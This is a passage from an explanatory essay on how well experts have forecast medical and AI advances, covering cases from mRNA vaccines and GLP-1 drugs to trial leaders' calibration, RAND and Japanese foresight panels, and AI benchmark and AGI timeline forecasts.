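| 2018 | The FDA approves patisiran, the first drug to carry RNA into cells inside tiny fat particles | Similar particles carry the mRNA |

*Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* describes the spike protein work as a spillover benefit of research on other viruses. Moderna, BioNTech (Pfizer's partner) and CureVac had worked on mRNA for more than a decade while public funders neglected it, according to *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines*. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* recounts that Sarah Gilbert's team at Oxford had already made a vaccine against MERS and planned how to respond to an unknown "Disease X".

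The first vaccination came 15 years after Karikó and Weissman's paper, which is an ordinary delay between a discovery and its medical use. A forecaster who looked only at past vaccines would have counted development time from 2020, but would have done better to estimate how many steps remained. By January 2020 fewer remained than for almost any earlier vaccine, though hardly anyone outside the field knew that.

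### Four other surprises

An advance counts as a surprise only if someone's earlier expectation is on record. A few well-known cases meet this standard, though the evidence is often a business decision rather than a stated forecast.

The first is the combination therapy that made HIV infection a manageable condition. In the early 1990s, companies bought life insurance policies from people with AIDS and collected the payouts when the sellers died, typically within about two years. Before premiums, a company that paid $60,000 for a $100,000 policy would earn about 29% a year if the seller died after two years, but less than 3% if the seller lived for twenty. In July 1996, researchers at a conference in Vancouver reported that combinations of three drugs could suppress the virus. Dignity Partners, one of the buyers, soon stopped buying policies from people with AIDS, and its share price collapsed.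 American deaths from HIV fell from about 43,000 in 1995 to under 17,000 in 1997.

These investors had a strong incentive to be right and good data on how long patients had lived, but they wrongly assumed that future patients would have the same treatments. The drugs were publicly known, since several were in trials, and Darwin and Harris had forecast this kind of drug in 1988.

Checkpoint drugs for cancer block signals that stop immune cells from attacking tumours. Merck acquired one, now called Keytruda, when it bought another company in 2009, and put it on a list of drugs to license to others. Many cancer specialists had lost faith in treatments based on the immune system after decades of failures, and Pfizer had stopped a large trial of a related drug in 2008. In 2010 Bristol Myers Squibb reported that its own checkpoint drug lengthened the lives of patients with advanced melanoma, and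 Merck then decided to keep Keytruda. The FDA approved it in 2014, and by 2023 it was the world's best-selling medicine, with annual sales of $25 billion. Merck would not have listed the drug for licensing if it had foreseen those sales, although the listing doesn't show that the company thought the drug was likely to fail.

Drugs that imitate GLP-1 had a similar start. Around 1990, Pfizer supported early research on the hormone as a diabetes treatment, then dropped it. Jeffrey Flier, a co-founder of the start-up that did the work, recalls that Pfizer saw no market for another injection besides insulin. In a trial published in 2021, people taking semaglutide lost about 15% of their body weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2% on a placebo. In 2025, Pfizer agreed to pay up to $10 billion for a company developing obesity drugs of this kind. Pfizer's original judgement was mainly about what patients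 would accept, so it was closer to a forecast of deployment than of whether the drug would work.

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. Every two years since 1994, researchers have tested such methods on proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100, and the organisers consider about 90 comparable to laboratory results. On the hardest proteins, the best team typically scored about 40 in 2016. The first AlphaFold scored just under 60 on them in 2018, and the second scored 87 in 2020. The second version's median score across all proteins was 92. Janet Thornton, who had worked on protein structure for decades, said afterwards that she had begun to think the problem would not be solved in her lifetime.

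Someone who extended the jump from 2016 to 2018 would have forecast nearly 80 for 2020, which was still too low but far closer than a forecast of slow progress. Thornton's comment is weaker evidence than a dated forecast, because people may exaggerate their past doubts once they have seen a success. AlphaFold also differs from the medical cases because researchers could test it within months on proteins with known structures, without waiting for patients to fall ill or recover. AlphaFold is one of several cases in which people underestimated AI progress.

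In all of these cases, somebody was already working on the advance while others dismissed or overlooked it. People were surprised by how well it worked or how soon. A forecaster in 1995 could have found GLP-1 and HIV drug combinations in the scientific literature, among hundreds of other ideas that produced little.

### Surprises that leave no record

Researchers can count failed promises by collecting old announcements and checking what happened, as Contopoulos-Ioannidis and Bailey and their colleagues did. They can't count surprises in the same way, because nobody records a forecast that was never made. If no newspaper in 1995 mentioned GLP-1 as an obesity treatment, a study of that year's newspaper forecasts would record neither a success nor an error. A follow-up study that starts with promises will therefore make medicine look more disappointing than it was.

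COVID-19 vaccines are unusual among medical advances that came early, because experts' forecasts were recorded beforehand. Everyone was waiting for a vaccine, so several groups asked experts when one would arrive and published the answers. Those answers make it easy to measure how overcautious the experts were. Nobody ran a comparable survey about weight-loss injections in 2010, so the evidence that they came as a surprise consists of company decisions and people's memories.

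The cases above were chosen because they are famous successes, so they can't show how often doubt was a mistake or prove that forecasters are too cautious. Suppose that 1,000 experimental treatments each have a 2% chance of transforming the care of some disease within ten years. A forecaster who gives each one 2% is perfectly calibrated and can expect a Brier score of about 0.02. About 20 will still succeed, and each will look like an embarrassing miss to anyone who remembers only that the forecaster thought it unlikely. The forecaster's correct doubts about the other 980 will attract no attention.

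To find advances that specialists did not foresee, a researcher could list the most important treatments of a decade and search for what specialists had written about each one ten years earlier, noting where they had written nothing. Researchers could also ask specialists about a long, fixed list of possible advances, including unlikely ones, and keep every answer. Such a list can still omit important advances. A panel that RAND convened in 2001 left out several innovations that later mattered.

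## How well medical experts do when they state probabilities

Most medical forecasts, like Heckler's, don't include a probability. The vaccine specialists of 2020 gave some probabilities, and researchers have asked a few other groups of medical experts to do the same. In the largest of these studies, people forecast their own clinical trials.

### Trial leaders and their own trials

Between 2013 and 2017, Benjamin and colleagues emailed the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials to ask how likely each trial was to close by its registered date, to recruit the planned number of participants, and to produce a statistically significant main result in favour of the treatment. The leaders of 740 trials answered. By June 2019, the researchers could check the forecasts about closing dates for 536 trials, about recruitment for 281 and about the main result for 104.

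| Event | Average forecast | Actual frequency | Leaders' Brier score | Base-rate Brier score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial closes on time | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Trial recruits the planned number | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Main result favours the treatment | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

The base-rate scores come from giving every trial the base rate for that event. The 27.3% base rate for punctuality was about twice the actual frequency, but it scored far better than the leaders' forecasts. The leaders would also have scored better on punctuality and recruitment by answering 50% every time.

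The ranking score is the chance that the leader of a random trial in which the event happened gave it a higher probability than the leader of a random trial in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

A third of the leaders gave at least a 90% chance of closing on time, and more than half gave at least a 90% chance of full recruitment. Of the 104 leaders, 23 gave at least a 90% chance of a positive main result. The high forecasts for the main result are hard to justify, because researchers often design a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit they expect. In such a trial, even a leader who is certain that the treatment works as well as expected should say 80%.

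Only one leader in six replied, which is the study's main weakness. Those who replied had publication records similar to those of 100 sampled leaders who didn't. They had no reward for accuracy, and nearly all their answers were multiples of five, so some were probably quick guesses. Others may have felt they should sound confident about their own trial. The scoring was also strict, since a trial that closed a day late counted as late. These problems could explain part of the gap between 72% and 13%, but probably not most of it.

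### Why punctuality was hardest to forecast

Benjamin and colleagues attribute the error about dates to the planning fallacy, but did not test it against other explanations. A simple calculation shows how the error could arise. Suppose a trial closes on time only if nine steps, such as ethics approval and contracts with hospitals, all finish on schedule. If each step independently has an 80% chance of doing so, and time saved on one can't make up for a delay in another, the chance that the trial closes on time is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. A leader who considers the steps one at a time will find each likely to go well and may then give the whole trial an 80% chance, which was the leaders' most common answer. Nine is an illustrative number of steps, chosen to fit the result.

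Some leaders may have registered a hopeful date to please a funder, which would make it a target rather than a forecast. But a leader who knew the date was unrealistic should have given it a low probability, and only 35 of the 536 gave it 10% or less.

A standard formula shows why the leaders did better on results than on dates:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the event happened. Uncertainty is *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of trials in which the event happened. Discrimination is the credit a forecaster gets for separating the trials in which the event happened from those in which it didn't.

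For punctuality, the calibration error was 0.41, the uncertainty was 0.12, and discrimination was almost zero. For the main result, calibration error was about 0.06, uncertainty 0.25 and discrimination 0.06. The leaders therefore had useful information about whether their treatments would work, but their optimism worsened their Brier score by about as much as that information improved it. Correcting the optimism while keeping the ranking would have given them a score of about 0.19. The same correction for punctuality would give about 0.12, which anyone could achieve by saying 13% for every trial.

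This difference is plausible because leaders have varying evidence about whether a treatment works. Some have strong results from an earlier trial, and others have only a hunch. But 464 of the 536 trials missed their date, and the leaders had little evidence to predict which 72 would meet it.

### Experts forecasting other people's trials

Trial leaders may be too optimistic because they care about their own trials, but outsiders also forecast poorly in an earlier study that Benjamin and colleagues cite. In that study, 137 oncologists each forecast the main results of five cancer trials. On average they gave the trials a 34% chance of success, and 40% succeeded, so as a group they were not too optimistic. But their ranking score was only 0.52, which means they could hardly tell the successful trials from the others. The average oncologist had a Brier score of 0.29, worse than always saying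 50%.

Specialists in breast and blood cancers did better in a later experiment. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) collected 1,217 forecasts from 148 experts about 25 trials. Some of the experts, chosen at random, first practised on five completed trials and learned how accurate they had been. Their Brier score was 0.21, against 0.22 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had ranking scores of at least 0.70, so they knew something about which treatments would work. This study and the earlier one each covered few trials, and a handful of surprising results could explain the difference between the two studies.

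Five research nurses predicted trial outcomes no better than someone who always guessed that a trial would stop early, even though research nurses often deal directly with participants and so might know better which trials will run into trouble. In *Clinical research nurse predictions of trial failure, recruitment and retention*, the nurses judged from trial plans whether each trial would be completed, stopped early or withdrawn. They were right in 11 of 23 cases, and 11 of the 23 trials had stopped early.

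Averaging experts' forecasts can improve them. Suppose two experts give probabilities of 20% and 80% to an event that doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.64, an average of 0.34, but their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The improvement of 0.09 equals the variance of the two forecasts. Pooling the 137 oncologists' forecasts improved their score from 0.29 to 0.25. If both experts say 80%, however, averaging changes nothing. Similarly, averaging AI researchers' survey answers doesn't remove an error they share.

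Neurologists may have shared an error of this kind. *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* (2020) collected forecasts from 71 neurology experts on the results of three trials, one each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and the nerve disease ALS. On the stroke trial, their combined forecast scored 0.340, worse than the 0.185 for a noncommittal forecast. These scores aren't comparable with the others because the study used a version of the Brier score for ordered results. On the other two trials, the experts did about as well as the noncommittal forecast. They were also overconfident, as only 44% of their 95% ranges contained the true result. Experts working on the trials were about as accurate as independent ones, so personal involvement can't be the only cause of such errors.

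Cancer researchers did even worse when they forecast whether laboratory findings could be reproduced. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, they estimated the probability that repeat experiments would confirm earlier results, and none of the five repeats did. Their forecasts of whether the new results would be statistically significant had an average Brier score of 0.55. The score was 0.61 for researchers with identified expertise and 0.52 for those with general expertise, so knowing the subject well did not help. Five experiments are too few to establish how often such work fails. But if specialists generally trust early findings this much, they will also expect too many of those findings to lead to treatments.

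### The RAND panels of 2001

Forecasts about medicine twenty years ahead take far longer to check. In 2001, the research organisation RAND convened panels of experts on Alzheimer's disease and on heart disease at the request of the US agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Each panel met for a day to discuss a list of possible innovations, and its members estimated the probability that each innovation would be in wide clinical use within 20 years. The median estimate became the panel's forecast.

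In 2017 and 2018, new panels rated 15 of these 17 forecasts as close to correct or directionally correct, and gave the old panels a B+ for Alzheimer's and a B for heart disease (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018, *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*). The table gives all five Alzheimer's forecasts and four of the twelve on heart disease. Its Brier scores assume that none of the nine innovations was in wide use by the end of 2021.

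| Innovation | Probability | Verdict in 2017–18 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's: genetic or metabolic tests of risk | 30% | Close to correct | 0.09 |
| Alzheimer's: prevention by targeting amyloid | 40% | Close to correct | 0.16 |
| Alzheimer's: prevention with other drugs | 40% | Close to correct | 0.16 |
| Alzheimer's: drugs that slow established disease | 30% | Close to correct | 0.09 |
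| Alzheimer's: drugs that improve thinking | 40% | Directionally correct | 0.16 |
| Heart: transplants from animals | 1–3% | Directionally correct | 0.00 |
| Heart: growing new blood vessels instead of surgery | 10% | Close to correct | 0.01 |
| Heart: pacemakers or defibrillators to control an irregular heartbeat | 50% | Not correct | 0.25 |
| Heart: magnetic resonance angiography | 100% | Not correct | 1.00 |

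The rating rule was lenient. A low probability from the original panel counted as close to correct if the innovation still seemed unlikely by 2021 and researchers were still working on it, so a forecast of 4% would have received the same rating as one of 40%. The forecast of 1 to 3% for animal transplants was almost perfect, yet it was rated lower than the 40% forecasts for preventing Alzheimer's. Some of the judges had also sat on the original panels, so they were partly rating their own forecasts.

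The five Alzheimer's forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.13. This is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but always saying 10% would have scored 0.01. The panel's probabilities add up to 1.8 expected innovations, and none arrived. That isn't strong evidence that the panel was too optimistic, because if its probabilities were right and the five outcomes were independent, the chance of seeing none would be 0.7² × 0.6³, or about 11%. The chance would be higher if the innovations tended to fail together.

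The forecast of a drug to slow established Alzheimer's looks better a few years after its deadline. The panel expected such a drug to slow the disease by 20 to 50%. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an antibody against amyloid, but few patients received it and its maker dropped it in 2024. Lecanemab, fully approved in 2023, slowed the disease by 27%, within the panel's range. The panel had suggested vaccines and secretase inhibitors, which reduce the production of amyloid. Companies had given up on most secretase inhibitors by the end of 2019, after several made patients' thinking worse. But an antibody does much the same job as a vaccine against amyloid would, so a generous judge could call the forecast right but late. Counting it as a success would raise the average Brier score to 0.21, because the panel had thought it unlikely, but would also bring the number of successes from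 none to one, closer to the 1.8 the panel expected.

The worst forecast concerned magnetic resonance angiography, a scan that was supposed to replace coronary catheterization, in which doctors thread a tube into the arteries of the heart. The panel's median forecast was 100%, so at least half of its members must have been certain. This failed forecast adds as much to a total Brier score as 100 failed forecasts of 10%. The scan still looked promising 22 months after the panel met, when clinical testing was starting. By 2017 some specialist hospitals were using a different type of scan instead of catheterization, so the panel was partly right about the general idea but named the wrong method.

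The panels also missed three innovations that the later judges considered breakthroughs: brain scans that show the proteins involved in Alzheimer's, replacement heart valves that doctors insert through a blood vessel, and pacemakers that coordinate the two sides of the heart. Shekelle and Goldman suspect that the choice of panellists was partly to blame, because the Alzheimer's panel had no imaging expert and the heart panel had no interventional cardiologist, the kind of doctor who works through blood vessels. Better panels might have missed them anyway, since none of the articles on future innovations that Shekelle and Goldman found from 1999 to 2001 predicted the brain scans or the valves.

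The researchers lacked the resources to check a third panel, on cancer and ageing, which might have lowered the overall success rate. That panel saw a 50 to 60% chance that drugs blocking telomerase, an enzyme that helps cancer cells keep dividing, would arrive within ten years, and expected the drugs to cure half of the patients who took them. The FDA first approved such a drug in 2024, for anaemia in patients with a blood disorder.

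### Japan's technology surveys

Japan has a much longer record of such forecasts. About every five years since 1971, it has surveyed experts on hundreds of technologies that might arrive within 30 years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer the questions, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least in part.

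Much of that success was partial. According to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), 28% of the topics from the first survey had fully come true about 20 years later, compared with 10% from the fifth. The share that had partly come true rose from 36% to 58%. The later surveys asked harder questions, so the lower rate of full success doesn't show that the experts got worse. Topics the experts expected fairly soon made up 24% of the first survey but less than 2% of the fifth.

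Researchers repeated the exercise in 2022 with 1,596 topics, mostly from later surveys, and again put the success rate at about 70% (Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023)). The sample was not easy, because it included 147 topics that earlier judges had marked as unrealised.

The 70% success rate gives little information about timing, because the judges did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones. Yokoo explains that it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. The individual dates she lists are less impressive. In 1977 the experts expected that by 1993 there would be a way to prevent cancer from spreading. In 1982 they put it at 1999 or 2003, in 1987 at 2002 or 2005, and in 1992 at 2007 or 2011. In the 2009 survey, experts expected general clinical use by 2032. The experts in 1992 also expected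 an HIV vaccine by 2003. The judges blamed technical problems for more than three-quarters of the medical topics that had not come true, which counts against Darwin's view that regulation was the main obstacle.

Some advances came early. Experts in the 1997 survey expected livestock to be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015, but Dolly the sheep was announced shortly after they answered. Yokoo also lists 13 topics from 1992 that were partly realised more than five years ahead of their forecast dates, nine of them in biology or medicine. Some of the verdicts are generous. The judges counted gene therapy for many inherited diseases, which the experts had expected in 2016, as partly realised by the end of 2009, almost three years before European regulators approved their first gene therapy.

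### Why long-range forecasts are hard to score

Most other collections of long-range forecasts are no easier to use. In *Past speculations of future health technologies*, Doos, Packer and colleagues (2017) gathered 685 health technologies from 15 forecasting studies published between 1986 and 2010. The forecasts looked a median of ten years ahead and included an effective HIV vaccine and an average lifespan of over 100. Doos and colleagues sorted the technologies by type and purpose but left it to others to test the forecasts' accuracy.

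For Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead in many fields. He concluded that we can learn very little from the old ones, because most forecasters gave no probabilities, had little incentive to be accurate and used vague terms. For example, one forecast from 1964 was that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000, which could mean one vaccine against everything or just wide use of several vaccines.

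Precise forecasts can also be scored incorrectly. A study of several hundred old forecasts, commissioned by Muehlhauser, treated each one as a prediction of when something would first happen. One forecaster predicted in 1978 that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. The study marked the forecast as wrong because the figure had already reached 55% in 1985.

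The best evidence Muehlhauser found came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' probabilities for political and economic events. These differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points over one or two years, and by about 16 points over longer periods, mostly three to five years. On the same scale, trial leaders forecasting their own trials' closing dates were off by about 64 points. The questions were too different for a fair comparison. Still, the results suggest that a longer wait need not make forecasts much worse, although three to five years is much shorter than twenty.

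### What structured methods improved

The RAND panels were more careful than many experts who wrote about the future on their own. Shekelle and Goldman found an article from 2000 predicting that replacement hearts, mechanical or from pigs, would be commonplace by 2009. The heart panel gave animal transplants at most a 3% chance by 2021. The panels' probabilities were also easier to check, since most articles at the time contained no clear prediction. It is less certain that the method made the experts more accurate, because people who write articles about the future may be more optimistic than those who join a panel, and nobody put the same questions to similar experts working alone.

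Repeated questioning makes experts agree more. Yokoo and Koshiba analyze a later Japanese survey in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*. The second round moved the expected date two or three years later for about a fifth of the topics and narrowed the range of answers for about half. Later dates are probably an improvement where experts start out too optimistic. But agreement can hide a good minority opinion, because a survey that reports the median can leave out the few experts who foresee a breakthrough. Yokoo gives cloning as an example.

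The wording of a question may matter more than the number of rounds. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, oncologists estimated how long 102 patients with incurable cancer would live by stating how many months half of all similar patients would survive. Exactly half of the actual patients lived at least that long. The individual estimates were imprecise, but overall they were well calibrated. This could be because the question required the doctors to think about a reference class, or because they had probably seen many such patients die, while someone who leads a trial may have run only a few. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Benjamin and colleagues asked leaders only about their own trials, and might have got answers closer to 13% by asking how many of 100 similar trials would close on time.

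## The record of AI capability forecasts

Like the trial leaders, the first AI researchers overestimated what their own work would achieve. Since 2021, however, most people who have assigned probabilities to AI progress have underestimated it.

### Early optimism

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. That took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

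Muehlhauser (2016) read the famous forecasts of this period in context and concluded that the hype was real and peaked from 1956 to 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work and in face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains at least one clear error, in Alan Turing's first name.

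A 1972 survey suggests that the boldest forecasters were a minority. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The first two groups were almost certainly too early, but the largest group may still be right.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They concluded that experts' predictions contradicted one another and closely resembled both non-experts' predictions and predictions that had already failed. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts warns that errors in that analysis cast doubt on the comparison with non-experts. AI Impacts still expects published dates to be too early because of two selection effects. It estimates a bias of around two decades from optimists entering the field, and of less than a decade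 from optimistic statements being published more often.

### Benchmarks that fell early

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had built a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems called MATH, set up a contest for professional forecasters. At the time, the best AI system solved 6.9% of the problems. Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters expected scores of 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. The score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so progress they had expected to take nearly four years took less than one. A team announced that result on the day the forecast fell due, so a one-day delay would have made the forecasters' error smaller.

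Steinhardt had also paid a group with a strong record about $2,500 for a separate forecast. The group forecast results for 2026, and 50.3% was already near the top quarter of the range it considered possible. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on a video benchmark, but they overestimated how quickly image-recognition systems would become resistant to pictures altered to fool them.

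Steinhardt's forecasts were more accurate the next year, and one bad miss seems to have been enough to correct him. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that his own forecasts for June 2023 were slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU, with both results well inside his range.

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. It asked, among other things, when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Across this question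 and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. The same kind of language model produced all four results, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large mistake than to four.

Overall, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts on the 38 questions settled so far. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

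### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will reach particular milestones. Its 2016 survey had 352 respondents. Alexander graded their answers seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The respondents had correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

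AI Impacts put the same questions to a mostly new group in 2022. Nine milestones came earlier than the respondents forecast and none came later, and eight of the nine fell outside their 90% ranges. The respondents didn't expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program had already beaten top players in 2019. Questions about milestones that had already been met can't explain all of the errors, because ChatGPT met five further milestones about three months after the survey, and the respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

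Alexander suspects that people choose a delay that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved back three years. If forecasters had learned nothing and kept giving the same delay, it would have moved back six. On this view, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because its habitual delays happened to match the pace of progress.

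Forecasts for the hardest mathematical milestone moved the other way. In 2016 the median forecast date for AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. By August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs that other software had checked. The first forecast was about 40 years too late and the second about 11.

The surveys' dates for human-level AI also moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047 in the 2023 survey, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. In 2016, respondents had given 2061 for machines that outperform people and 2138 for full automation. Grace regarded the two as different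 wordings of the same question, yet the answers were at least 69 years apart in every survey, so few respondents are likely to have had a settled view.

### What went wrong in Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a model known as Bio Anchors. It estimated when developers would have enough computing power to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. She used the human brain, among other things, as a guide to how much computation this would take. She then estimated the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently programs use it. If growth is constant, the calculation is:

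Years to wait = log(compute required ÷ compute available now) ÷ log(annual growth factor)

The forecast's central date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, concludes that most of the premises held up but that the date was about twenty years too late. Cotra was nearly right about chip spending and prices, but she expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Together with some smaller errors, this led her to predict that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

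An error in the growth rate greatly changes how long a trillionfold increase is expected to take, from about 21.6 years at 3.6-fold a year to 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. When a later researcher put the measured growth rates into an updated version of the model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

Cotra based the efficiency estimate mainly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She lowered the figure because she thought narrow benchmarks might improve unusually fast. She also told readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, so a careful reader could have identified it as the weak point in 2020.

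Scott Alexander wrote the retrospective and the survey article, and he also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives much sooner, so he isn't a neutral judge. *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and nobody can check that estimate yet. The objection is sound. The growth rates are measurements, but "twenty years too late" compares a forecast from 2020 with what people expect in 2026. If AGI took until 2050, Cotra's date would look very accurate.

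### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. Solving another is one of the hardest tests of AI, and several groups of forecasters predicted when AI would do it.

On Metaculus, 73 people answered clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* and sensibly gave a 1% chance of success before July 2025. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its regular panel of AI experts. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median forecast for AI solving one of the problems, or substantially helping to, was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Another Metaculus question is about when an AI system will solve one independently and have the proof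 published in a journal. Early in 2025 the median answer was December 2033. By the middle of 2026 the forecast, from only 17 people, had moved in the wrong direction, with the median at December 2035 and the chance of success before 2030 down from 39% to 26.5%.

*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, June 2026) reported that the best AI system had solved six of ten new research-level problems. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science (September 2026).

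The experts were clearly too cautious about the mathematics, but their forecast for 2027 may still score well. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute recognizes the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who noticed this rule, gave only 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Since the proof appeared in September 2026, the institute can't recognize it until late 2028. The experts' 10% for 2027 will therefore earn a Brier score of 0.01, although the solution appeared more than a year before the deadline. In the one earlier case, the institute took seven years. A similar wait would push recognition to 2033, and doubts about 2030 would also be scored as correct.

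The Metaculus question could be harder to settle because it requires a system "operating independently". According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

Mayland gave a lot of weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Early in 2025, Hassabis said that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, which pointed to mid-2026. He was wrong that DeepMind would solve it, but his date was only a few months too early. On this question, his forecast was far more accurate than the panels' forecasts, even though he had a product to promote.

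### Self-driving cars and radiologists

Forecasts about self-driving cars were much too early. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla launched a small robotaxi service in one city in June 2025, with an employee in each car. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that self-driving cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024.

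Zimmer's forecast was mainly about deployment. In 2020, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in part of the Phoenix area, so the basic capability existed before his deadline. Expanding to each new city required mapping, permits and expensive vehicles. Musk was wrong about capability as well as deployment, because Tesla's cars could not drive without supervision in 2020.

The institute's panel has since forecast the share of trips for the end of 2027. The experts' median was 7.3%, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland assumed it would double each year, which gave him 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He thought the experts had paid too little attention to regulation and physical obstacles.

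The most famous failed forecast about AI in medicine came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record of more than 1,200 training places in radiology, and many employers struggled to hire radiologists.

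Hinton's remark combined a forecast of AI's capability with advice that made sense only if AI was deployed quickly. The forecast was partly right. In a Swedish trial of 80,000 women, radiologists using AI to read breast scans found about 20% more cancers than those working without it, and did 44% less reading. But radiologists also choose which scans to do, talk to other doctors and take legal responsibility. Cheaper readings may also lead doctors to order more scans. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. If medical schools had followed his advice in 2016, they would have made the shortage of radiologists worse.

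### AI 2027 and other forecasts for 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, and their median dates were somewhat later, but many readers took the title as a firm forecast.

AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that by the middle of 2025 the best system would fix 85% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue, about $20 billion, was slightly above the predicted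 $18 billion. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, arrived on time and struggled to find users outside coding, as the scenario had predicted.

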